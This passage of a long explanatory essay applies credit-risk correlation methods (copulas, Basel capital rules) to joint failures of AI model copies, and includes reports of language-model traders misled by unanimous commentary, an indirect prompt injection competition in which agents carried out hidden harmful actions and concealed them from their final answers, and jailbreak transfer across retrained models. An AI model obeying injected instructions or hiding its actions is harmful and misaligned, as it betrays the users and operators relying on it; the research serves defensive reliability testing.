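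Comparing AI failures on good and bad days can mislead in the same way. In the standard bank model, an asset correlation of 20% gives a failure correlation of 2.4% when each borrower fails 1% of the time, and 8.0% when each fails 10% of the time. If harder tasks raised the failure rate of every copy of a model from 1% to 10%, the failure correlation could more than triple without the copies being any more closely linked.

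### Large falls coincide more than large rises

Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, tried to separate real increases in correlation from apparent ones. They first warned that sorting days by volatility can make a constant correlation appear to rise. If two markets follow a normal distribution with a constant correlation of 0.50, and an analyst splits the days in half by the size of the first market's move in either direction, the correlation will be 0.21 in the calmer half and 0.62 in the more volatile half.

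They avoided this by looking only at returns beyond a threshold in one direction, in both markets. Under a normal distribution, the correlation among these returns falls towards zero as the threshold becomes more extreme, instead of rising. With an overall correlation of 0.80, it is 0.48 when both returns are more than one standard deviation above average and 0.14 when both are more than four above. This happens because both returns have to be large to enter the sample, and as the threshold rises, how far one lies beyond it becomes a weaker guide to how far the other does. A correlation that rises with the threshold therefore can't be a by-product of volatility, because under a normal distribution this selection would lower it.

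Longin and Solnik used 456 monthly returns from the five largest stock markets between 1959 and 1996. For the United States and Britain they found these correlations:

| Distance from the average return | Falls | Rises | Expected under a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points or more | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 3 points or more | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 5 points or more | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
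| 8 points or more | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 points or more | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The correlation between large rises was almost exactly what the normal distribution predicts, while large falls became more correlated as they grew. The correlation was 0.505 for falls and 0.124 for rises, averaged over the four pairs of markets that include the United States, with thresholds chosen to suit each market. The difference was significant in three of the four pairs. Longin and Solnik concluded that falling markets raise the correlation and that volatility alone does not.

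Although the data cover 38 years, those thresholds left only about 16 to 25 falls in each market, so the evidence is limited. The 1987 crash does not account for the result, since Britain had 19 months with returns below −10%. In *Increased Correlation in Bear Markets*, Campbell, Koedijk and Kofman built a different estimator, based on the losses of whole portfolios, that avoids the volatility bias. They also found significantly higher correlation in extreme returns. Part of the rise in correlation in bad times therefore appears to be real.

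### Tail dependence

A *copula* is the part of a joint distribution that describes how variables move together, separately from how each behaves alone. Two credit models can have the same default probability for every borrower and the same correlations between borrowers, yet differ in how often extreme values coincide. *Tail dependence* measures this as the probability that one variable is among its worst q% of values, given that another is among its own worst q%, as q shrinks towards zero.

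The one-factor model that banks use has a *Gaussian copula*, which comes from the normal distribution and has zero tail dependence unless the correlation is exactly 1. The *t copula*, which comes from Student's t distribution, has positive tail dependence. A modeller can build it from the Gaussian one by multiplying every borrower's hidden credit quality by the same random number, drawn afresh each year. The number is usually close to 1, but in a rare year it is large and pushes every borrower further from the middle, so all those on the weak side fall far below the default threshold together. Such years are more frequent when the t distribution has fewer degrees of freedom.

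The table gives the chance that a second variable is in its worst q% when the first is in its own worst q%, for a correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom.

| Worst share q | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 2.3% | 26% |

At the 5% level, the Gaussian and t copulas are fairly close and would be hard to distinguish using a short record. At the 0.1% level, which is used to set bank capital, extremes coincide about five times as often under the t copula. For two borrowers with a 1% probability of default and an asset correlation of 20%, the chance that both default is 0.034% under the Gaussian copula and 0.15% under the t copula. The default correlation is 2.4% under the Gaussian copula and about 14% under the t copula.

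The t copula doesn't describe markets accurately either. It predicts that extreme rises coincide as often as extreme falls, whereas Longin and Solnik found that only falls departed from what a normal distribution predicts. They suggest models that switch between a good regime and a bad one in which correlation is higher.

### Pooled mortgage debt before 2008

Before 2008, dealers commonly used the Gaussian copula to price collateralized debt obligations, including those made from mortgage securities. Suppose each mortgage in a large pool has a 5% chance of default, and a senior claim on the pool loses money only if more than 30% of the mortgages default. With an asset correlation of 20%, the chance of a loss under this model is 0.43%. Three changes to the assumptions give very different answers.

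| Model | Asset correlation | Default probability of each mortgage | Chance that the senior claim loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | 20% | 5% | 0.43% |
| t copula, four degrees of freedom | 20% | 5% | 2.7% |
| Gaussian copula | 40% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Gaussian copula | 20% | 10% | 3.5% |

Ignoring tail dependence makes the senior claim look about six times safer than it is under the t copula. When house prices fell across the United States at once, mortgages from different regions defaulted together, and claims that investors had considered almost riskless lost money.

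The copula was only part of the problem. In the other rows, doubling the asset correlation does nearly as much damage as changing the copula, and doubling the default probability does more. Lenders had relaxed their standards, and the data for both inputs came largely from years of rising house prices. A Gaussian copula with inputs from a bad period would have given a much better warning than one with inputs from a good period. Tail dependence matters most to people who have to rely on inputs from ordinary conditions, as most operators of AI models do.

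### How bank rules allow for stress

Regulators have accounted for stress in the capital rules in several ways. The simplest is a surcharge on loans to large or unregulated financial institutions, for which the Basel Committee multiplies the asset correlation by 1.25. The rule does not derive this figure from data. For a borrower with a default probability of 0.1%, the surcharge raises the correlation from 23.4% to 29.3% and the required capital by about 35%. The surcharge is permanent, so banks hold the extra capital without first having to recognise a crisis.

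The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* to market risk, the risk that prices move against a bank, deals with correlation more directly. The bank calculates its capital requirement three times: with the correlations set in the rules, with those correlations multiplied by 1.25 (up to a limit of 100%), and with lower correlations. Each lower correlation is 75% of the original or twice the original minus 100%, whichever is higher. The bank must meet the largest of the three requirements.

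The rules include the low scenario because some positions lose more when correlations fall. If two positions would each lose 100 in a stress and their correlation is 0.5, the rules combine the losses by adding their squares, adding twice the correlation times their product, and taking the square root of the total.

| Scenario | Correlation | Two positions that lose together | One position that hedges the other |
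|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.375 | 165.8 | 111.8 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 173.2 | 100.0 |
| High | 0.625 | 180.3 | 86.6 |

Higher correlation between two assets increases risk for a bank that owns both, but reduces it for a bank that uses a position in one to offset a position in the other. Higher correlation can also help or hurt operators of AI models. Several models are better at checking one another when their errors are less correlated, but a small trial release is informative only if the trial copies fail in the same way as the full fleet.

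Correlations can rise in one market while they fall in another. The three scenarios do not cover that combination, because the bank adds up all its types of risk within each scenario before choosing the largest total. If a bank held both pairs in the table, in different risk types, its requirement would be 277.6, from the low scenario, but the worst cases for each pair separately add up to 292.1.

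The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks with permission to use their own models to calculate *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, as if the current portfolio went through the worst twelve months in a record that goes back at least to 2007. Because all the risk factors come from the same bad year, the calculation includes that year's correlations. The rules also limit the benefit a bank can claim from diversification across interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit. The bank has to average a figure calculated with its own correlations and one that adds up the five types of risk.

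For defaults, the bank runs a separate model with a 99.9% confidence level over one year. The bank must estimate default correlations from share prices or *credit spreads*, the extra interest that investors demand from riskier borrowers, using at least ten years of data that include a period of stress. Banks asked whether they could add other data, such as rating histories, to correct a bias in correlations from share prices. The Committee said no, although economists have not settled whether such a correction is needed. Default records tend to give lower correlations than share prices, so excluding them usually means that banks hold more capital.

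The rules forbid a bank from picking a high correlation for portfolios with both gains and losses from defaults and a low one for portfolios with only losses, which would reduce its required capital in both cases. They also state that ordinary backtests can't validate a default model at this confidence level, so banks have to rely more on stress tests and similar checks, which must go beyond past events.

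### Traders that read the same misleading news

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models behave under stress in a simulated market for a single asset. The researchers set the asset's true value, which started at 100, rose to 120 after 33 rounds and fell to 90 after 66, out of 100 rounds. Language models traded alongside *noise traders*, simple programs that buy and sell at random. In each round, the price rose if the traders bought more than they sold and fell if they sold more. The researchers varied the share of language models from none to all of the traders and measured the average gap between the price and the true value.

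Every model received a signal of the asset's fair value. When that signal was sound, adding language models improved the market. With no noise traders left, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking followed how strongly each model traded on a given gap between price and value.

In the stress test, every agent received eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one version, the commentary was generic and pointed in different directions. In the other, all eight pieces asserted that the fair-value signal was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. With the generic commentary, every order the models placed moved the price towards the true value. With the misleading commentary, the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.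 When language models made up the whole market, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. The models' mistakes pointed the same way, so they did not cancel out as the noise traders' mistakes mostly did.

An operator who had tested these models only with the generic commentary would have seen no orders in the wrong direction, and so could not have calculated a failure correlation. The commentary that led to wrong-direction orders was a common factor absent from that test.

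The experiment exaggerates what would happen in a real market, where traders read different sources and some doubt what they read. Here, every agent received the same eight unanimous claims in all 100 rounds, and no agent could profit from noticing that they were false. The misleading version also had only three runs for each combination of model and market share, and each market contained copies of only one language model.

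Ross and colleagues argue that using models from more providers would not remove the main cause of the problem. They base this on a separate experiment and some algebra, and did not run a market with several providers' models in it.

In the experiment, seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between price and value, then correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher for pairs with higher scores on general tests of ability, but pairs from the same provider did not differ significantly from the rest. On average, the remainders were correlated enough that a group's variance could not fall below about half that of a single model, however large the group, so the effective number of independent models could not exceed about two.

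This is weak evidence about providers. The models that Ross and colleagues list come in pairs from four companies, so only about three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider, and a real difference between same-provider pairs and the others could easily have gone unnoticed. Kim and colleagues, with hundreds of models, did find such a difference. Each model in Ross and colleagues' data also appears in six pairs, so the 21 observations are not independent, and the link with ability looks more certain than it is.

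The algebra is more convincing. It splits the unexplained part of each model's behaviour into three components:

behaviour = part shared by the model family + part shared by everyone + part specific to the agent

Agents from different families share only the second component, so their correlation is its variance divided by the total variance. If the three variances were 4, 4 and 2, two agents from the same family would have a correlation of 0.8, and two from different families 0.4. A large mixed group would still be worth at most about 2.5 independent agents. Misleading news that reaches every agent adds to the second component, so a second provider helps only if its model interprets the news differently or doesn't read it. An operator may therefore reduce the correlation more by changing where some copies get their information than by changing the models.

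### An attacker chooses the input

The main difference between stress on borrowers and stress on models is that a recession hits borrowers whether or not they are vulnerable to it, whereas an attacker looks for the input that makes a model fail.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent evidence, from a competition run with several AI companies and government institutes. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file of code. An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for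 Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes on each model kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of weaknesses to find.

The 0.5% rate is for a single attempt. An attacker who can keep trying will need about 200 attempts on average to succeed and can then reuse whatever worked. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), one attack succeeded, with minimal changes, on 58% of the tasks tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those on Llama 3.3 70B. These models are now old, but the result still matters because agents doing different jobs, whose ordinary failures would be almost unrelated, failed on nearly the same text.

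The 2026 figures may be too high. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer without adaptation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. They also published 95 attacks that worked on the open-weight model Qwen and on none of the closed models, so some weaknesses are specific to one model. However, they chose the attacks for that property, so the number can't be used to estimate how common such weaknesses are.

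The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they come to process information in similar ways. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) adds that developers often train smaller models on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller models can inherit its exploitable defects. It also points out that the usual measures miss these shared weaknesses. Success rates are measured for each model separately, and transfer tests check whether a single input works on several models, but a real attacker can choose the set of inputs that does the most damage across all the models in use.

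In the earlier fleet of 10,000 instances, failures had a correlation of only 0.0009 because few instances shared a task. If each instance fails 1% of the time, about 100 fail on a typical day, with a standard deviation of about 31. But if an attacker finds a text that makes an instance fail 60% of the time and gets it in front of every instance, about 6,000 fail. The ordinary correlation could not have predicted this, because it depends on how often instances happen to receive similar inputs, and the attacker has given them all the same text.

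Assume for simplicity that the failure rate is exactly 1% on every day without an attack. If an attack comes once in 1,000 days, the failure correlation over the whole period is about 0.03. If one comes once in 100 days, it is about 0.22, and if there are no attacks, it is zero. The correlation therefore depends on how often somebody attacks the model, even if the model and its weakness stay the same.

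Bankers can at least argue that recessions will be about as frequent as in the past, but attackers respond to the defences and to what there is to steal. A quiet year may only mean that nobody has yet found a text that works or had a reason to use it. A stress period in past logs is also a poor substitute for the stressed year in the Basel rules, because the developer has probably already trained the model to resist last year's attacks.

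### Designing a stress test for joint failure

Several published methods put AI models under stress, but most measure how often one instance fails or how good its answers are. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sends the same request many times, varying the wording and temperature, to find failures too rare to appear in a single run. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) rewrites prompts for groups of agents to include contradictions, too much material, ambiguity or outdated evidence. In its example, about the soundness of an invented bank, the rewritten prompts made the agents more cautious. These methods are useful for applying stress, but to measure joint failure, an operator also has to run many instances at the same time and record which ones fail together.

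A simple design varies three things: the difficulty of the tasks, the load on the servers and staff, and hostile content in what the instances read. Two levels of each give eight combinations, including one with no stress. The combinations are worth testing because one kind of stress can disable a defence against another. For example, a busy system might skip a slow safety check.

Within each combination, the operator needs many separate occasions. An occasion might be 100 instances that start at the same time on different tasks. The next should use a different hour, new tasks and, where the combination calls for it, a new hostile text. If every occasion used the same hostile text, the test would sample only one such text, however many instances took part. Forty occasions of 100 instances for each of the eight combinations would take 32,000 runs. Judging by the banking simulations with forty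 years of records, forty occasions should be enough to detect a large rise in correlation but too few to detect a small one.

The operator then counts how often an instance fails and how often both instances in a pair fail, for every combination. The invented results below show how to read these counts. The last column is the counterpart of the asset correlation, the value that would produce the observed joint failures in the one-factor model.

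| Condition | One instance fails | Both in a pair fail | Failure correlation | Hidden correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 0.034% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Hard tasks | 10% | 1.7% | 8% | 20% |
| High load | 3% | 0.50% | 14% | 44% |
| Hostile content | 10% | 5.0% | 44% | 74% |

Hard tasks more than triple the failure correlation, but the hidden correlation stays at 20%. As in the Hong Kong example, the instances fail more often but are no more closely linked. Load and hostile content raise both correlations, so the instances do become more closely linked. Hard tasks and hostile content produce the same failure rate, but joint failures are almost three times as common with hostile content. A test that recorded only failure rates would make the two look equally dangerous.

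The hidden correlation assumes a Gaussian copula, an assumption that fails in a crisis, so the operator should also look at the number of failures on each occasion. If 39 occasions have two or three failures each and one has 70, the average correlation does not show the occasion with 70, which is the most important result.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a test in which five fraud-detection agents receive the same transactions, some with familiar kinds of fraud and some with new ones, and the tester measures how similar their answers are. Comparing familiar with new fraud is a good idea, because agents that disagree on the familiar kinds may all miss the new ones. But agents also give similar answers when they are all right, so the tester should count the frauds that every agent misses.

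Load is hard to reproduce in a small test, so an operator who tests with a tenth of the fleet should also use a tenth of the staff. Difficulty is easier to vary, but the operator has to measure it by how often other models or people fail, because Zhang and Martinez found that models rate the difficulty of problems poorly.

Hostile content is the hardest to test, because the result depends on how skilled the testers are at attacking. Dziemian and colleagues note that new attacks can easily get past defences that blocked every attack in earlier tests, and they plan to repeat their competition with new scenarios. Testers should therefore be able to adapt their attacks to the model's behaviour, as real attackers do. Even then, a better attacker might cause a higher failure rate than any the testers reach.

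## Can independence across live deployments be tested?

A stress test covers only the conditions its designers thought of. Live use adds conditions that nobody planned, and it leaves records that an operator can search for signs of joint failure. But "our copies fail independently" can mean four different things. In order of how easy they are to test, they are:

1. Runs on the same input fail independently of one another.
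2. Failures do not cluster by any known group, such as the operator, the server or the day.
3. Different versions of a model, or different training runs, fail independently.
4. There is no common shock that could hit every copy but has not happened yet.

Anyone with access to a model can test the claim about identical inputs. Finding clusters of failures requires a good log, and comparing training runs requires several trained models. No realistic amount of data can rule out a shock that has never occurred.

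### Repeated runs on one input

A researcher can send one input many times, spread over different hours, and average the results in batches of ten. If the runs are independent and single results have variance v, the batch averages have variance v/10. Anything that shifts a whole batch, such as a changed system prompt, makes the averages vary more than that.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent one physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. They looked for regular cycles in the batch averages, then shuffled the order of the averages 1,000 times, which destroys any link with time, and kept the cycles that were stronger than in 95% of the shuffles. Six cycles passed, with lengths from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. They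 attribute about 20% of the variance in the averages to these cycles, and suggest that providers may save computing power at busy hours.

Their published figures make this doubtful. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers from a model that never changed would have a variance of about 0.0068. The strengths given for the six cycles imply an actual variance of about 0.0069, whereas real cycles of the stated size would have raised it to about 0.0083. The shuffling test also covered nearly 90 cycle lengths, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, so about four would pass in pure noise. For this one question and model, answers from different hours look independent or very nearly so.

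Chance causes less day-to-day variation when the same tasks are repeated every day. *GardenBench* (2026) gave a set of current models the same tests daily and plotted two weeks of results from August 2026. Every model's accuracy fluctuated a little, with Claude Opus 5 among the steadier ones and two DeepSeek V4 models moving the most. Suppose a model fails 20% of 100 tasks. With new tasks each day, chance alone would give the daily failure rate a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the tasks stay the same and runs on a task have a failure correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation from chance is only 1.8 points, because most tasks turn out the same way every day. A researcher who used the 4-point figure for repeated tasks could miss a real difference between days.

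### Operators, servers and days

In live use, the tasks differ, and the log records which group each belongs to, such as its operator. Suppose 50 operators each run 200 tasks, with an overall failure rate of 5%. If failures are independent, the number of failures per operator has a mean of 10 and a variance of 200 × 5% × 95% = 9.5. If failures on tasks from the same operator have a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99, so the variance roughly triples to 28.4.

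To test for this, the analyst squares the gap between each operator's count and the mean, adds up the 50 squares and divides by 9.5. If failures are independent, the result averages about 49 and exceeds 66 5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.01, it averages about 146. The table gives the test's approximate chance of detecting correlations of different sizes, assuming the operators' underlying failure rates follow a bell curve.

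| Failure correlation within an operator | Variance relative to independence | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5% (false alarms) |
| 0.001 | 1.2 | 25% |
| 0.003 | 1.6 | 77% |
| 0.005 | 2.0 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | over 99.9% |

The test detects small correlations well because each group is large, but it estimates their size only roughly because there are only 50 groups. If the observed variance is exactly three times the binomial value, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.005 to 0.018.

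When failures are very rare, the bell-curve approximation breaks down, and shuffling is safer. Suppose the 10,000 tasks contain only 20 failures, and five of them belong to one operator. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the operator labels across tasks, leaving the outcomes fixed, and counts how often any operator gets five or more failures. This happens in about two shuffles out of 1,000, so chance is a poor explanation.

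To test whether servers affect failure rates, the analyst should shuffle server labels only among tasks of the same type, because operators bring different tasks and some are harder. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Two operators whose customers ask those two kinds of question would have very different failure rates even on identical servers. The analyst should also shuffle each conversation as a unit, since Anthropic's sticky routing in 2025 sent whole conversations to the wrong servers.

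Every request belongs to an operator, a server and a day at once. Statisticians call such groups *crossed*, and they separate their effects with a *variance-component* or *mixed-effects* model:

log-odds of failure = average + task type + operator effect + server effect + day effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of failure to the chance of success. The model treats the operator, server and day effects as draws from three separate bell curves, and the software estimates the width of each. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that defence testers use such models to allow for day-to-day differences in performance while still drawing conclusions beyond the few days of a trial.

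The method is also used for benchmarks. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes applying it to 22 language models. A group of the models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of problems, one about tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less from run to run but more from question to question, so repeated runs fail together more often on those problems.

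After estimating the separate correlations with a statistical model, the analyst can add up their effects on the total number of failures. The invented figures below are for 10,000 requests. Each request shares its operator with 199 others, its server with 499 and its day with 999.

| Shared circumstance | Number of groups | Correlation it causes | Added to the design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 50 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
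| Server | 20 | 0.002 | 1.0 |
| Day | 10 | 0.004 | 4.0 |

Adding 1, the design effect for independent requests, gives a total of about 8, so the 10,000 requests are equivalent to about 1,250 independent ones. The day contributes most because so many requests share a day, even though its correlation is less than half the operator's. The day's correlation is also the hardest to measure, since the log covers only ten days.

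The statistical model cannot separate the effects of groups that always occur together. If one operator's requests all run on one server, a high failure rate could be due to the operator or the server. A provider can solve this by sending each request to a random server, which makes the log data from a randomized experiment. Outsiders can't control the routing, so they can separate the two effects only if it happened to mix operators across servers.

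Passing these tests shows only that the recorded groups do not matter much. Failures caused by the same faulty software library may look independent if the log does not record which libraries each copy used. The analyst can also test for causes that change continuously, such as server load, by rescaling time as economists do for corporate defaults.

### Ten repeats are not ten tests

The cases so far included failures to analyse, but often a tester sees none and may be too quick to count every run as evidence. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, the bound that banks use for loans without defaults puts the failure rate below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

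But suppose the tester ran 300 tasks ten times each, and the failure correlation between runs on the same task is 0.9. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 330 independent ones. The bound rises to roughly 3/330, or 0.9%, nine times as high.

This conversion is rough for rare events because the effective number measures how much a failure rate varies, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. ρ alone does not determine that chance. All three patterns below have a correlation of about 0.9 between runs on the same task.

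| How failures fall on tasks | Upper bound after 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| A few tasks fail on 90% of runs, and the others never fail | 0.9% |
| Each task's failure probability follows a beta distribution | 0.8% |
| On 90% of tasks all ten runs share one outcome, and on the others the runs are independent | 0.5% |

A simpler rule avoids the problem by counting each task once, which gives a bound of 3/300, or 1%. This bound holds whatever the correlation, because ten runs on a task are at least as likely to expose a fault as one run. It is slightly too cautious, but the tester has little choice, because estimating ρ requires seeing whether the next run repeats a failure, and the record contains no failures.

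Repeated runs are still useful when a model sometimes fails. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of beta distributions to results from one system and reports that five runs per task were enough to track a reference based on 80.

The same rule applies to customers. In Zhao's example, an operator would accept a customer-support model only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of its conversations about billing disputes contain a serious failure. A test of 120 independent conversations with no serious failures is enough to show this. If the 120 conversations instead came from 12 customers, ten each, and failures depend mostly on the customer's circumstances, the safe upper bound on the failure rate is about 22%.

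### More clean tests, less confidence

Correlation can also extend from one test to the next across different tasks. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out what happens when an assessor only suspects this. In their model, x is the chance that a test fails, and λ is the chance that a failure is followed directly by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster and so do successes. If λ is 1, the tests either all pass or all fail, so a system with an x of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of passing a series of any length.

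They calculated the lowest confidence an assessor could reasonably have that x is below a target after a series of tests without a failure. Their target was 1 in 10,000, which assessors had used for part of the safety system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. If the assessor allows a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated, this minimum confidence rises at first, then falls towards zero as more tests pass. If the assessor assumes the tests are independent, it only rises.

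An invented example shows why. Before testing, the assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that the system is good and fails independently on 1 test in 100,000, and a 35% chance that it is bad and fails independently on 1 in 1,000. The assessor gives the remaining 5% to a bad system that has the same average failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but whose tests either all pass or all fail.

| Tests passed without a failure | Confidence that the target is met | Confidence if the 5% possibility is ignored |
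|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | over 99.9% |

The first 10,000 passes rule out the bad system whose failures are independent. But even the good system should fail about ten times in a million independent tests, so a million passes suggest that the tests cannot reveal failures. Salako and Zhao mention that the tests may be too easy, or that whatever judges the results may miss the failures. The second is a real danger when one language model marks another's answers.

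The fall towards zero depends on the assumption that no system is perfect. Salako and Zhao note that if the software might contain no faults at all, preliminary results agree much better with the calculation that assumes independence. That possibility is reasonable for a short program with one job but hard to defend for a language model. Their figures are also deliberately pessimistic, because they place the assessor's doubts where they most weaken the claim of reliability. The figures are therefore best used to check such a claim. If a small doubt about independence would overturn it, the tester should change the tests or the judge instead of running more of the same tests.

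### One version is one draw

A log from a million copies of one version is enough to estimate that version's failure rate very precisely, for example at 2% of requests. An operator planning for the next update also needs to know how much the failure rate varies between versions, and estimating that variance takes logs from at least two versions.

Researchers can measure how much a model's behavior depends on arbitrary training choices by training it again with a different *random seed*, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* for systems that handled images, medical scans, text and patient records. Models that did equally well on ordinary test data differed on stress tests, which check behavior under unusual conditions,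 because of choices as arbitrary as the seed.

The most thorough evidence on language models comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Chang and colleagues did three main training runs on each of 25 mixtures of text, then made two models from each run by safety training with different seeds, for a total of 150 small models. They ran each of more than 3,000 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They then correlated these rates across prompts for pairs of models, after removing the effect of sampling noise.

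| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same main training run, with different safety-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same training text, but separate main training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A second training run on the same text therefore changes which prompts a model fails on almost as much as training on different text does. But 0.811 is still high. On the prompts that broke one model most often, a model from another run on the same text broke only about 7% less often. Retraining makes the failures of two versions somewhat less alike, but an operator running both would still find that most prompts that break one also break the other.

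The overall failure rate also varied between models, with the training text accounting for about 49% of the variation, the main training run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. One model's average rate typically lay 3.4 percentage points from the average for its training text. The automatic judge counted a failure to refuse on about 53% of attempts, and at that rate the spread is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.005. However many times someone tests one model, the results provide no more evidence about what its training text produces than roughly 210 independent trials would.

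The automatic judge missed some refusals, and a correction based on human labels lowered the 53% to about 28%. Human labels on four of the models still showed that models from the same run agreed more closely. The largest models had a billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which is tiny by current standards.

Larger models may vary less from one training run to another. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in their random seed. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones did not. If this continues at the largest sizes, test results for one version would be a better guide to the next, but an update would also do less to keep the two versions from failing together.

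The effects of changes made after the main training can still vary a lot. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that further training on harmless-looking tasks made models more harmful every time, but by different amounts across five seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gave a model with 35 billion parameters the same extra training in three separate runs, and the share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%. If a developer had released one of those two extreme versions, and an operator considered each equally likely, the operator would expect an average failure rate of 22% and a correlation of about 0.21 between the failures of any two copies.

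A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of the spread. The same study put the standard deviation of its scores at 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If ten runs gave the same standard deviation, the interval would be 3.0 to 8.0, and with thirty runs it would be 3.5 to 5.9. According to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), which studies medical imaging, allowing for this variation increases the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

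Only developers can repeat the training, and it takes a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment with ten models of 7 billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. Repeating just the safety training takes much less time, but in their own experiment that captured the smallest share of the variation.

A developer could instead treat past releases as the sample. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). After ten good releases in a row, the next one has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. The paper calls the assumptions behind the formula probably optimistic, since each new product differs from the old ones. With language models, the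 data and training method often change between releases, as well as the seed.

### A shock that has not happened yet

Suppose each day carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that makes all copies fail at once. The chance of a whole year without such an event is 0.999³⁶⁵, or 69%. This is the same for ten copies or ten million, because they all go through the same 365 days.

| Days without a shock | Chance of this, if the daily chance of a shock is 1 in 1,000 | Highest daily chance not excluded at 95% confidence |
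|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 9.5% |
| 365 | 69% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 5% | 0.1% |

To rule out a shock with a daily chance of 1 in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years. One year without a shock rules out only shocks that would come more often than about once every four months. In a fleet of 10,000 copies, a shock that comes once in 1,000 days and makes every copy fail adds an average of 10 failures a day, as many as an ordinary daily failure rate of 0.1%. Yet a year's log has about a 70% chance of containing no such shock.

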